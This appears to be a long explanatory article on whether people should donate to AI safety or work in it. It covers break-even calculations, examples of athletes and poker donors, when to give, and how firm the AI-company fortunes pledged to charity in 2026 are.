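People can switch between donating and working in the field. Kaufman's job at Google funded about $2 million of the couple's donations over 13 years and built skills that were useful later. Earning first also suits people who are unsure which problem matters most, because redirecting money is easier than changing careers.

Earning to give can fail if people get used to their income and stop wanting to give. 80,000 Hours used to worry about this a lot, but says many people have stuck to their plans by making public pledges and spending time with other donors. Abramovitch, however, met a "shocking" number of people who said they were earning to give but didn't seem to give much, particularly to AI safety.

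Very rich people can give and work at the same time. In the example, someone who gives $10 million a year buys about 13.3 researcher-years. If they also work unpaid as an ordinary researcher in a job that would otherwise stay empty, they add one more, an increase of 7.5%. Spending that time choosing better grants could easily do more good. Raising c from 0.5 to 0.6 would add 2.7 researcher-years, and avoiding projects that other funders would have paid for would also raise a.

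A donor with unusual skills may still do more good by working in the field. Someone who could start an important organisation that nobody else would start might have a q well above 2.7. They could also fund it themselves and avoid months of fundraising.

### People or donors in 2026

80,000 Hours' latest advice strongly favours direct work. By early December 2026, Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* was asking for people to help strengthen and pass the state's proposed rules. Wiblin's colleague Luisa Rodriguez urged readers to apply for several jobs before Christmas and spend 2027 working on AI safety, arguing that it could be the last year in which most people can make a difference. If so, a career that produces its first large donation in 2030 is a poor plan, but someone who already has money can still use it in time.

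80,000 Hours published a reworded version of its *Earning to give* page in late November, and still thinks some readers should shortlist the option. In the previous version, it said that earning to give is not typically the best way to make an impact, but may be best for people who suit a high-paying job and have no equally good alternative.

Muehlhauser makes the strongest case that the field now needs people more than money. He told 80,000 Hours that most of the institutions AI needs don't exist, such as bodies to investigate accidents and check companies' safety claims. Many could attract large grants if someone were willing to build them. Muehlhauser works for the biggest funder in the field, and knows more about what it can't find than about good projects it would turn down.

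Todd still lists donating first among the ways to help without changing careers. He also said that METR, which tests AI models, had about 30 potentially valuable projects but only enough staff for one or two a quarter. At that rate, the list would take roughly four to seven years to finish. This is a better argument for joining METR than for donating to it, unless METR can use the money to hire people who would not otherwise work on AI safety.

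The case for new donors is stronger for organisations that want backers other than Coefficient, because such backers are scarce. Groups that investigate AI companies also have good reason to avoid money from those companies or their staff, so Anthropic's new millionaires may do little to help them, even if they give billions.

If a gift to a group like this displaces nothing and 80% of it becomes extra work, the break-even gift for someone with a q of 1 is $375,000 a year, half the figure in the original example. A person who could give $100,000 would still fund only about 0.27 researcher-years. Direct work is usually the better choice for them if the job they can get would otherwise stay empty, and donating is usually better if an equally good applicant would otherwise take it.

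## Athletes, entrepreneurs and other high earners as donors

A person has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less than other people would by doing it. A footballer might be an excellent campaigner for AI regulation, but should still play football if the income they would lose could pay for ten good campaigners.

With the break-even rule's original values, every $750,000 donated buys one extra researcher-year. Under this rule, people should keep earning if the gifts they would no longer make after leaving their careers would buy more researcher-years than their own work in the field would add.

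| Person | Yearly gift that depends on the job | Researcher-years it buys | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete who earns $50 million and gives a fifth | $10 million | 13.3 | Keep playing |
| Founder with $500 million in shares who will give half | $5 million, if leaving would cut the shares' value by 10% | 6.7 | Depends on how much the company needs the founder |
| Business owner who earns $4 million and gives a quarter | $1 million | 1.3 | Close, and often possible to do both |
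| Engineer at an AI company who earns $750,000 and gives a fifth | $150,000 | 0.2 | Work in the field |

### Four worked cases

The world's 50 highest-paid athletes earned a total of $4.1 billion over 12 months, and each earned at least $54.6 million, according to *The World's 10 Highest-Paid Athletes*, a Forbes article from May 2026. A fifth of that total would be $820 million, or about 44% of what donors may give to AI safety in 2026. The athletes' average age is 30, so many of them could play for another five years.

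Over those five years, the athlete in the example gives $50 million, which buys about 67 researcher-years, or 13 a year. Leaving sport to work in the field would do more good only if the athlete's work were worth more than that of 13 funded researchers. Even if displacement reduced the gift's value by a fifth, as in the original example, and only a tenth of the money became extra work, the gift would buy 2.7 researcher-years a year.

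Athletes' incomes can change quickly. Twenty of the 50 athletes on the list were not on it the year before. Brock Purdy, a quarterback for the San Francisco 49ers, made an estimated $79.1 million on the field, almost all of it from two bonuses, and Forbes expects this to drop to $23.4 million over the next year. If he gave a fifth of his playing income, his donation would fall from $15.8 million to $4.7 million, which would still pay for about six researcher-years. No woman made the list. Coco Gauff, the best-paid female athlete, earned about $33 million in 2025, and a fifth of that would pay for almost nine researcher-years.

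Giving much less would reverse the answer, because 1% of $50 million pays for only 0.67 researcher-years. But a fifth is a lot to ask, since the Forbes figures are before taxes and agents' fees. If those take half, a fifth of gross earnings is two-fifths of what the athlete keeps, before any tax deduction for the gift. Retirement also changes the answer, because an athlete who no longer earns a salary can give from savings while working in the field.

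For the founder, the effect of leaving on the value of the shares matters more than the size of the fortune. The planned $250 million gift would fund about 333 researcher-years, and most of it doesn't depend on the founder staying. If leaving would cut the value of the shares by 10%, the gift would shrink by $25 million. Staying for five years to prevent this would preserve $5 million of giving a year.

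If the founder would contribute as much as one funded researcher, leaving and staying are equally good when leaving lowers the shares' value by 1.5%. A founder who would contribute as much as five, which is plausible for someone who can build and run an organisation, should leave unless doing so would lower the shares' value by more than 7.5%. This assumes that the founder can eventually sell at roughly today's price. Someone who has founded an AI company must also consider the good or harm that the company does.

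The business owner's choice is much closer. A $1 million gift funds 1.3 researcher-years, so closing the business to become an ordinary researcher would be a small mistake. Closing it could be a very good decision if the owner would fill a senior job that would otherwise stay empty. Many owners can also cut their hours. If working half-time in the field would reduce their gift by a quarter, they would lose 0.33 researcher-years and gain half of what they would contribute full-time, which is worthwhile if they would be at least two-thirds as useful as a funded researcher.

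The engineer's gift of $150,000 pays for about ten weeks of one researcher's time. Engineers also have skills that safety organisations need, so direct work is usually better if the job would otherwise stay empty. Unvested shares, which employees lose if they leave too early, could reverse this. If the engineer would forfeit $2 million in shares a year and would have donated half of it, the gift lost by leaving rises to $1.15 million, which would pay for 1.5 researcher-years. Shares the engineer already owns don't count, because the engineer can still donate them after leaving.

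The engineer's role at the company also matters. An engineer on the safety team is already doing direct work. If the engineer instead makes models more capable, the harm from speeding up AI could easily outweigh the benefit of ten weeks of somebody else's research.

### What athletes have given

No athlete is publicly known to be a major donor to AI safety. One could be giving anonymously through a donor-advised fund, but Manifund's list of funders includes no athletes. An athlete who gave $10 million a year would match what Manifund expects from the GTR AI Safety Fund in 2026.

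The best-known attempt to direct athletes' money to cost-effective charities is High Impact Athletes (HIA), which the New Zealand tennis player Marcus Daniell founded in 2020. HIA reports more than 430 elite athletes and over $6 million raised, but the same page also gives the number of professional athletes as more than 230. Depending on which number is right, HIA has raised about $14,000 to $26,000 per athlete in six years, and some of this came from fans and amateurs. The athlete in the example would give more than the whole $6 million in one year.

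Many of the pledges are small. The tennis player Gaby Dabrowski gives $20 for every game won, and the high jumper Hamish Kerr gives $1 for every centimetre cleared, so he gives $230 for a jump of 2.30 metres. The golfer Ryan Fox gives $1,000 for every round without a bogey.

None of this money appears to have reached AI safety. High Impact Athletes has six funds, which cover violence against women, mental health, global poverty and health, climate change, factory farming, and disability. Its *HIA Causes* lists charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation, StrongMinds, The Humane League and the Clean Air Task Force, but none that works on AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war. Daniell himself gives to four charities that work on animal welfare, climate and safe water, according to the organization's *donate like Marcus Daniell*.

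Athletes can be hard to recruit as donors, Daniell said in *Podcast interview #5* (2021) from Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. Many don't know at the start of a year how much they will earn, so they are reluctant to commit in advance. Tennis players live on prize money and pay for their own flights and coaches. Even at the highest level, many weeks end at break-even or a loss, Daniell said in the forum discussion *Are there any other pro athlete aspiring EAs?* (2020).

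HIA therefore tells athletes with uneven incomes to wait until the season ends and then choose an amount or a percentage. It counts athletes who give at least 2% of their income as pledgers, but it also accepts people who give less, and "ambassadors" who only promote the idea. Daniell said that 60–65% of the athletes who took a call agreed to join. That is a very good response, but athletes can join without giving anything. For a star who earns $50 million a year, even the 2% minimum for pledgers would be $1 million.

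The most common reason for refusing was wanting to give to local charities. Some athletes already had their own foundations, and others worried about sponsors. One was interested in climate charities, but the athlete's agent didn't want to offend a clothing sponsor that used recycled plastic. AI safety would probably be harder to promote than climate work, because it has no local beneficiaries to visit and an agent may not want a client to criticise an industry that could sponsor them.

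HIA also needed funding for itself. It had directed only a little over $100,000 to charities by October 2021. Pablo reports in *High Impact Athletes* that HIA had received $460,000 in grants by July 2022, mostly from the Future Fund, which was part of Sam Bankman-Fried's philanthropy.

### Poker players and Elon Musk

Daniell modelled HIA on Raising for Effective Giving (REG), a group for poker players. The players Liv Boeree, Igor Kurganov, Phil Gruissem and Stefan Huber founded it in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *Raising for Effective Giving*. Members pledged at least 2% of their gross winnings, or roughly 5–10% of their net income, according to GiveWell. REG recommended a mix of GiveWell's top charities and organisations linked to effective altruism.

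REG's parent organisation, the Effective Altruism Foundation, reported in its *Review of fundraising activities of EAF in 2018* that $9.97 million in donations to other charities went through REG and a service that made foreign donations tax-deductible. It estimated that $5.55 million of this, or 56%, would not have been donated otherwise. The two projects cost about $171,000 to run, plus staff time that it valued at $375,000.

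Most of the REG money came from the Double Up Drive, a matching campaign that brought in $5.44 million that December. The foundation took credit for all $2.72 million of the matching money, because the matching donors had learned about effective altruism through REG. It took credit for only about a fifth of the gifts they matched, since many people would have given anyway. This implies about 20 cents of extra donations per dollar of match money. That estimate rests on guesses about individual donors, whereas Karlan and List found 8 cents in an experiment.

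Some of the poker money went to AI safety. In 2017 the players Dan Smith, Martin Crowley and Tom Crowley joined REG in offering to match $1 million in gifts to ten organisations. The research nonprofit MIRI was one of them and reached its limit of $300,000 in matching funds, according to MIRI's *End-of-the-year matching challenge!* (2017). The campaign helped MIRI again in 2018, according to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019).

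Double Up Drive reports $29.9 million in donations since 2014, about five times HIA's total. Its 2025 drive raised $1.15 million for ten charities, a fifth of what the December 2018 campaign raised.

People disagree about why poker players have given more. Ryan Carey, replying to Daniell's 2020 post, pointed out that poker players calculate expected values for a living and may therefore find effective altruism more natural. Several people found this condescending to athletes, and one added that the top earners in sport make at least ten times as much as those in poker. Jonas Vollmer, a co-founder of REG, agreed with Carey about how poker players think, but said that many professionals are less wealthy than they seem. The totals are also a poor basis for comparison, because Double Up Drive's figure includes gifts from the public and REG had a six-year head start.

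Kurganov came much closer to directing a very large fortune. *Elon Musk donates $5.7 billion*, a forum copy of a February 2022 Bloomberg report, says that Musk had recently enlisted Kurganov to keep in touch with grantees and consider their proposals. Almost all the recipients Bloomberg discussed had been dealing mainly with him. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in *Elon Musk reportedly wanted to entrust his fortune* (Prater, 2022), Musk gave Kurganov a job at his foundation and pledged over $5 billion for him to direct to charitable causes. Musk reportedly also wanted Kurganov to take charge of giving away the rest of his fortune, but Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, objected.

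By July 2022, Kurganov had left the foundation and had not advised Musk for about six weeks. There is no good evidence that this period brought large sums to AI safety. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is Elon Musk on board with effective altruism?* notes that Musk gave a sum of about this size to his own foundation rather than directly to working charities.

Still, moving just 1% of the $5.7 billion to good projects would have given them $57 million, over three times Kurganov's poker winnings of more than $18 million before expenses. But a single adviser's access to a billionaire can end at any time, as Kurganov's did after several years of increasingly close contact with Musk.

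### Fame, contacts and independence

Daniell thought athletes' influence over their fans could matter more than their own donations. Some evidence suggests that well-known people can bring in donors. The University of Oxford (2022) credits the podcast host Sam Harris with an "instrumental role" in introducing listeners to Giving What We Can. But this is praise for a supporter, and it doesn't show how much extra money the listeners gave.

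Judging by the figures from High Impact Athletes, fame seems better at attracting many small gifts than a few large ones. The organization claims more than 175,000 donors. If they gave the whole $6 million, they averaged about $34 each. Suppose a star has 10 million followers and one in 10,000 of them donates $100 to AI safety. That raises $100,000, a hundredth of what the athlete in the example gives in a year. To match that gift, one follower in a hundred would have to donate.

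Whether athletes can change public opinion about AI is even less clear. Fans may trust a footballer's opinion on football boots but ignore it on AI. There seems to be no published test of athletes' influence on the issue, but a star could run one fairly cheaply by sending a message to a random half of a mailing list and surveying both halves a few months later.

Contacts with other rich people are probably worth more than a large audience, because one convinced millionaire can give as much as thousands of fans. The entrepreneur Erik Bergman tried to use such contacts at a meeting of founders and investors. According to Founders Pledge's *Safeguarding the Future of Humanity*, he put up $100,000 and let the others vote on how to divide it among four organisations that reduce risks from new technologies. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group, received the most, $43,280. The vote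 may have interested some founders in the cause, but all the money was Bergman's, so its success depends on how much the others gave later.

Independence from AI companies may be the most useful thing an athlete or an ordinary business owner can offer besides money. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that Redwood Research, which investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's agents, depends on a grant from Coefficient. Stan adds that the next wave of such funding is waiting for AI companies to go public. An organisation that investigates these companies would be safer with some donors whose wealth doesn't depend on them.

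This can also make the gift go further. With no displacement and 80% of the money becoming extra work, the athlete's $10 million would fund about 27 researcher-years instead of 13. But small groups may not be able to use that much. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* reports $1.8 million from individual supporters, or $3.4 million with matching, against a goal of $6 million. The athlete's gift would have been nearly four times the shortfall, so dividing it among several organisations would be better.

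### Advice for an entrepreneur

In the thread *I make several million dollars per year*, a business owner asked for help on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write. The entrepreneur had suddenly begun earning several hundred thousand dollars a month and had saved about $2 million. They also had a few hundred thousand followers, mostly owners of small and medium-sized businesses, and their work left most of the week free.

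Several people recommended learning about the field first. One suggested making a few small trial gifts and then perhaps a large one by the end of the year, while keeping enough to be financially secure. Another thought about $400,000 might be enough to join the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a "speculation granter", one of a small group who can fund its applicants. The entrepreneur could then see who was applying, question them and read other funders' reasoning. At the usual break-even values, a gift of that size buys only about half a researcher-year, but what the entrepreneur learned could improve every later gift.

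Opinions differed more on where the money should go. A MIRI employee thought that METR and Redwood did good work but weren't short of money, while Palisade and Apollo could use more. Someone involved in running the Long-Term Future Fund wasn't sure whether to recommend it, though another person called it underfunded and very effective. The fund has since begun closing. The fund's representative suggested that donors spend a few hours choosing one or two promising organisations, publicly ask for criticism of them, and repeat this until a choice survives the criticism, so that they don't have to trust any one expert.

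The same person thought that even one essay or popular post could be quite valuable if the entrepreneur used their real name, because it would show that successful business people take the risk seriously. Writing one costs almost nothing and doesn't require giving up the business. Others warned that clumsy regulation or fearmongering could push AI research into secret or military projects. One person questioned this, saying that a military project might be more cautious than a Silicon Valley company.

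A worse suggestion was to pay social media influencers to raise concerns about AI "organically" over several months. If the payments became public, they would discredit both the entrepreneur and the cause. The risk is much lower if the influencers disclose that they are being paid.

The best warning was that rich donors are surrounded by people who want their money, and can easily mistake projects that flatter them for projects that achieve a lot. The thread itself illustrated the problem. One person recommended research into genetically enhancing human intelligence, and admitted to working for a company in that field. Another was confident they had a plan to make AI enlightened in the Buddhist sense, and asked the entrepreneur to help find people who could understand it. Some of these projects may deserve money, but the entrepreneur should get advice from people with nothing to gain before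 funding any of them.

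## Giving now or later, and how firm a pledged fortune is

Someone who has decided to give $10 million to AI safety can hand it over this year or invest it and give more later. The better choice depends on the return from investing, how fast other funding grows, how much the donor would learn by waiting, how soon transformative AI may come, and the risk that the donor loses the money or stops wanting to give it.

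A simple formula combines these. Waiting t years does more good than giving now when:

((1 + r) × (1 − h) ÷ (1 + g))ᵗ × L > 1

Here r is the yearly return, g is the yearly growth in the field's spending, and h is the yearly chance that the money never does any good because AI arrives first or the donor backs out. L is the value per dollar of the projects the donor would choose after waiting, divided by that of the projects they would choose today. The formula assumes that the value of a marginal dollar falls in proportion to the field's spending.

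Suppose the donor invests $10 million at 7% and gives it away two years later, when it has grown to $11.4 million. If the field's spending triples in that time, each dollar does a third as much, so the later gift achieves only what $3.8 million would achieve today. Giving now achieves about 2.6 times as much. If there is also a 10% chance each year that the money comes too late, that ratio rises to 3.2.

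Tripling is plausible, since Manifund's rough figures suggest that AI safety donations may more than triple between 2025 and 2026 alone. With such fast growth, even borrowing to give now could make sense. MacAskill raises this option, alongside saving, in *When should an effective altruist donate*. In the example, a donor who borrowed to give now and repaid the loan with money they would have given later would come out ahead at any interest rate below about 73% a year.

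Waiting does more good than giving now when the field isn't growing and the donor has a lot to learn. If spending stays flat, the yearly chance of losing the opportunity is 5%, and a newcomer can find projects 1.5 times as good after two years of study, waiting does 1.55 times as much good. Waiting is also better when other funders are about to leave. In two years, $10 million in bonds paying 4% grows to $10.8 million. If the field's spending halves in that time, each dollar does twice as much good, so the later gift does 2.2 times as much good as the earlier one.

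Wanting to learn more first is a poor reason for donors to hold back all of their money, though, because they probably learn more from making a few small grants than from watching other people make them.

### Patient philanthropy

The economist Philip Trammell has developed the best-known case for waiting. Most funders prefer to see benefits soon, even when later benefits would be just as large. A patient funder cares equally about people whenever they live. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models what happens when both kinds of funder pay for the same public good.

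In the simplest versions of the model, the patient funder spends nothing early on and the impatient one spends nothing later. The impatient funder already pays for more present work than the patient one thinks ideal, so the patient one does better to invest for later work. This gives the impatient funder an advantage, because they can spend freely now and leave the patient one to fund the later work. In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell found that patient funders would invest all their money for long periods.

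Trammell compares a patient funder who follows their own preferences with one who must act as if they were less patient. The gain from acting patiently grows as the funder's share of the starting budget shrinks, typically without upper limit. This matters for minimum-payout laws, such as the 5% rule for US foundations, because a fund that must pay out its whole return can't grow.

Trammell's *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020) adds that a patient donor must consider how their own spending plan changes other people's. This is displacement over time, because impatient funders who know that someone is saving for 2040 have less reason to save for it themselves.

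Trammell also helped set up a fund on these lines. According to Inside Philanthropy (2021), it started with $1 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, and the hope was to raise $100 million. Trammell expected it to do the most good after "a really sharp spike in need or a fall in funding". At a return of 5% a year after inflation, $1 million would grow to about $131 million in a century.

80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’* raises some of the obvious objections. Humanity might destroy itself before the fund spends anything, or people might become so rich that they no longer need its help. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* points out that a donor could give $10 billion to poor people now and let them invest it. At 7% a year, they would have $8.68 trillion in 2126. If they would rather spend the money sooner, a donor who wants to help them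 needs a good reason to make them wait. Trammell could reply that the fund is for people alive in 2126, who have no say in what today's recipients do.

For AI safety, the first objection is the serious one. If investments return 7% a year, the field stays flat and the donor learns nothing by waiting, giving now is better than waiting once h is above about 6.5% a year. Anyone who thinks transformative AI will probably arrive within a decade should use a higher h than that. Tallinn seems to agree, since he gives tens of millions of dollars a year to AI safety now.

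### A model of spending before AGI

Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a model for this problem in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In the model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk and wants to maximise the probability that AGI goes well.

Each year the funder divides spending between research and influence over how companies and governments develop AI. Both have diminishing returns. In the main estimate, doubling yearly spending on research makes the stock of research grow only 1.23 times as fast. Influence also gets more expensive as more groups compete for it. Whatever the funder doesn't spend earns interest, at 20% a year at first and 8.5% later.

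In the model, the probability of success follows an S-shaped curve, so the first and last units of preparation add little and the middle ones add a lot. The model then finds the spending plan with the best chance of success, averaged over the years in which AGI might arrive. It gives later years somewhat less weight, because another catastrophe might happen first or other people might solve the problem.

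The table shows the approximate share of its capital that the funder should spend each year, on average, between 2022 and 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | AGI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer thought that funders were spending at most 3% a year at the time, so the model recommends faster spending than that in every case. The hard row has the widest range because of the S-shaped curve: a funder has to spend quickly to reach the steep part if AGI is close, but can save and reach it later if AGI is decades away.

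In the model, saving is sometimes the better choice even when AGI is probably close. This can happen when success is unlikely in the near term but would become much more likely after a few decades of preparation, so the funder bets on AGI arriving late. The risk from other catastrophes also has to be low, and influence must either stay affordable or not matter much.

If a warning let the funder spend 10% of its money in the last six months before AGI arrives, the model's score, a discounted probability of success, would rise by 36%. Surprisingly, the prospect of such a warning makes it better to spend faster beforehand.

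More money also justifies faster spending. Increasing the starting budget from $4 billion to $40 billion raises the score from 0.32 to 0.67. It also raises the best yearly spending rate, because the funder can aim immediately for the steep part of the curve. This supports spending faster now if large new donations are likely.

The results depend on about 40 inputs that the user can change. Cook supplied the default values and said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". In the case with medium difficulty and AGI around 2040, the post gives the best plan's advantage over spending a constant 4% a year as 14.9% in one place and around 30% in another. The default values are also optimistic about how much money helps. A 10% increase in the budget, or $400 million, raises the score by about 1.5 percentage points. That is roughly $2.7 million per basis point, a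 tenth of the price in the illustrative example of risk reduction.

Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out research funded by others. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI, that returns stay the same as the field grows, and that no new donors appear. The last two assumptions don't fit conditions in 2026 well.

The model bases its starting budget on $32.3 billion in effective altruist wealth, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. The post came out on 24 October 2022, shortly before he lost that fortune. His exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Without his money, the movement's wealth would have grown by about 6% a year since 2015 instead of 21%. Cook and Corlouer had tested growth as low as 5% and still found that funders should spend faster than they were, so their main conclusion still holds.

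Other models give lower rates. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* also concludes that donors should spend faster if AGI is close, but it never recommends spending more than 5% a year. The post says that its model is wrong. The two models' highest rates differ by a factor of seven, so a donor shouldn't rely on either for a specific rate.

Expecting advanced AI too late seems to hurt a funder's results more than expecting it too early. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, considers a funder who is almost certain of the wrong date and then corrects the mistake. Switching from a medium to a short timeline improves the result by 40%, and switching from short to medium improves it by 20%. On these numbers, a donor who can't decide between the two should lean towards spending early.

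### Giving before the new donors arrive

In December 2025, Kaufman argued for giving early because a donation adds proportionally more to a charity's budget before funding from others grows. He imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from others in one year and $10 million in the next. A donor with $200,000 could give it all in the first year or split it evenly between the two. Giving the second $100,000 in the first year would raise that year's budget by 9%, while giving it in the second would raise that year's budget by only 1%.

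Kaufman warned that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, could fail or take a long time to go public, or that its employees could want to fund other things. The first two risks now look less worrying, but nobody can yet rule out the third. Kaufman cited a prediction market forecast that Anthropic would go public around June 2027, but it did so seven months earlier, at about five times the $300 billion valuation he had mentioned.

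He followed his own advice. *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* says that he and his wife had given half of their income since 2014, but drew on savings to give 81% in 2025. They did so partly because money was expected from people who had grown rich from AI. A bigger reason was the speed of AI progress, which they thought left little time to influence how it goes.

His argument is weaker for someone deciding in December 2026, because the field has already grown a lot. If the field's spending rises by only 50% over the next two years, giving now is worth 1.3 times as much as waiting, instead of 2.6 times.

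### How much Anthropic's donors have promised

Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $97.17. By 23 November they had fallen to $87.64.

The charitable promises are almost entirely in shares, so their value changes every day. The table's figures are in billions of dollars and are based on share counts in Anthropic's filing and estimates by the news site TechCrunch.

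| Source | At $83 a share | At $87.64 a share | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 70 | 74 | No timetable announced |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | 66 | 70 | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Seven co-founders' pledges | 112 | 119 | Partly from spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| **Sum** | **249** | **263** | |

The Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic owns outright. It holds 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the total on 30 June. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% above a baseline, which TechCrunch reports is the $83 debut price. The first addition would therefore require a share price of about $124.50. In October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not disclosed who would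 oversee the fund or whom it would support. Anthropic has since promised to publish more about this in the coming months.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for every share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for every share that newer employees pledge. When the shares were at $95, TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged $23 billion and that the match would add $53 billion. That is about $2.30 from the company for every dollar pledged.

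The founders' promise is the largest and the least firm. They have pledged 80% of about 1.69 billion shares, but the filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't settled how much to give, when, or to whom. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the promise's value at $37.8 billion early in 2026. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) more than doubled that estimate in October.

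The founders can give away their shares without losing control of the company. They vote together through a separate company that holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Sataua explains that a founder can stay in this voting company while keeping only 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the stock market debut. This removes a common reason for founders to delay giving.

None of them can give much yet. Anthropic's lock-up, which stops insiders from selling shares after the company's debut, lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the founders. Both periods can end earlier, after Anthropic reports certain quarterly results. Many employees can't give away most of their shares before spring either. Shares that then go into donor-advised funds could stay there for years.

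### How much may go to AI safety

No one knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. If 1% of the $249 billion did, the field would get about $2.5 billion, somewhat more than donors may give it in 2026. If 10% did, it would get about $25 billion, more than 13 years of donations at that rate.

Anthropic's plans give reason for caution about how much of the fund will go to AI safety. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company intends to keep much of its public-benefit work, including safety research, in-house and to use the fund for other kinds of giving. The company has named AI's effects on jobs as one possible use. Three of its recent commitments are not mainly for AI safety: $200 million for research and action on the labour market, $150 million for fellowships that place early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities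 in the San Francisco Bay Area.

Anthropic's founders and employees may choose different causes. Transformer reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco early in 2026, over twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. But Anthropic has 5,300 employees, so this is weak evidence about most of them. Those who do follow effective altruism may prefer to fund malaria nets or animal welfare. The Associated Press reports that at least one co-founder was expected to donate to a US government savings programme for children.

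A donor can still make a rough guess. If the founders eventually give half of what they pledged, and a tenth of that goes to AI safety, the field would receive $5.6 billion at the debut price, or about three years of donations at the 2026 rate. There is little evidence for either fraction, and the total changes in proportion to each.

In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving across all causes. That is 20 times what AI safety may receive this year. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with science projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" and doesn't happen automatically.

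The historian Benjamin Soskis thinks AI donors may move faster than earlier ones because they see great danger and great promise in the technology. But he says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation already owns its shares, so its wealth doesn't depend on anybody keeping a pledge. Olson puts its stake at 26% of OpenAI, worth about $130 billion. The dollar figure seems out of date, since it implies that OpenAI is worth only $500 billion. At OpenAI's later valuation of about $850 billion, the stake would be worth around $220 billion.

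The foundation has given away very little by comparison. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million for 208 nonprofits, mostly community groups, and Manifund counts no AI safety grants from it that year. Even the $250 million that Manifund expects it to give in 2026 would be only about 0.1% of the stake. At the 5% rate that applies to private foundations, a $220 billion fund would pay out $11 billion a year.

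The foundation's slow start is understandable, because it can't easily sell a large part of its stake while OpenAI is private and it has had to hire people to choose grants. Still, its record so far shows that the size of an endowment is a poor predictor of next year's giving.

### What became of earlier promises

The Future Fund, which gave away money from FTX and its founders, is the worst precedent for relying on a pledged fortune. When it launched in February 2022, it planned to give at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed more than $160 million. Its staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

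Recipients could lose even money they had already received. When a company goes bankrupt, those managing its affairs can try to recover gifts it made earlier and use the money to repay creditors. This is called a clawback, and it can apply to a charity that did nothing wrong. Effective Ventures, which housed several effective altruism groups, later agreed to repay $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

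The promises also did damage before anyone asked for money back. Some people had left their jobs to start AI safety projects with this funding. When it disappeared, more people were competing for roughly the same amount of money as before the promises.

Unlike FTX, Anthropic sells a real product and its employees earned their shares legitimately, so Kaufman told Transformer that nobody would claw back their donations even if the whole AI industry collapsed. A collapse would still stop future gifts, and charities that had expanded in expectation of them could be in serious trouble.

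The Navigation Fund is a more encouraging example, and it shows that a slow first year doesn't mean a donor has broken a promise. The cryptocurrency billionaire Jed McCaleb endowed it with about $1 billion, and it announced it would give $20 million a year. It made $4 million in grants in its first year, but by 2025 the figure for all its causes had passed $60 million.

The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010, has the longest record. Signers promise to give away most of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank critical of concentrated wealth, examined the 57 original US signers and found that only one living couple, John and Laura Arnold, had given away enough to meet the pledge. Of the 22 signers who had died, eight had met it.

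Most of the living signers haven't broken their promise, because they can still leave the money in their wills. But many are getting further from fulfilling it. The 32 who were still billionaires had become 166% richer since 2010, after inflation. Most of what the original signers had given had gone to private foundations, which may take decades to spend it. A promise to give eventually is worth much less than its face value to a cause that may have only a few years.

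David Callahan, the founder of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give modestly or not at all at first, partly because they are busy. He expects Anthropic's founders to keep their promises eventually, since they will have few better uses for so much money. If he is right, they will give what they pledged but may not do so soon.

A pledge becomes firmer when the donor transfers the shares to a foundation or a donor-advised fund, because the donor can no longer take them back, though charities may still have to wait for the money. A signed grant with payment dates is firmer still. Until then, charities would do well to prepare in ways they won't regret if the money doesn't come. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor people, is building a supply chain for the cheap phones that recipients need. The Associated Press reports that GiveDirectly is only cautiously optimistic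 about a boom in giving.

### Wealth that rises and falls with AI

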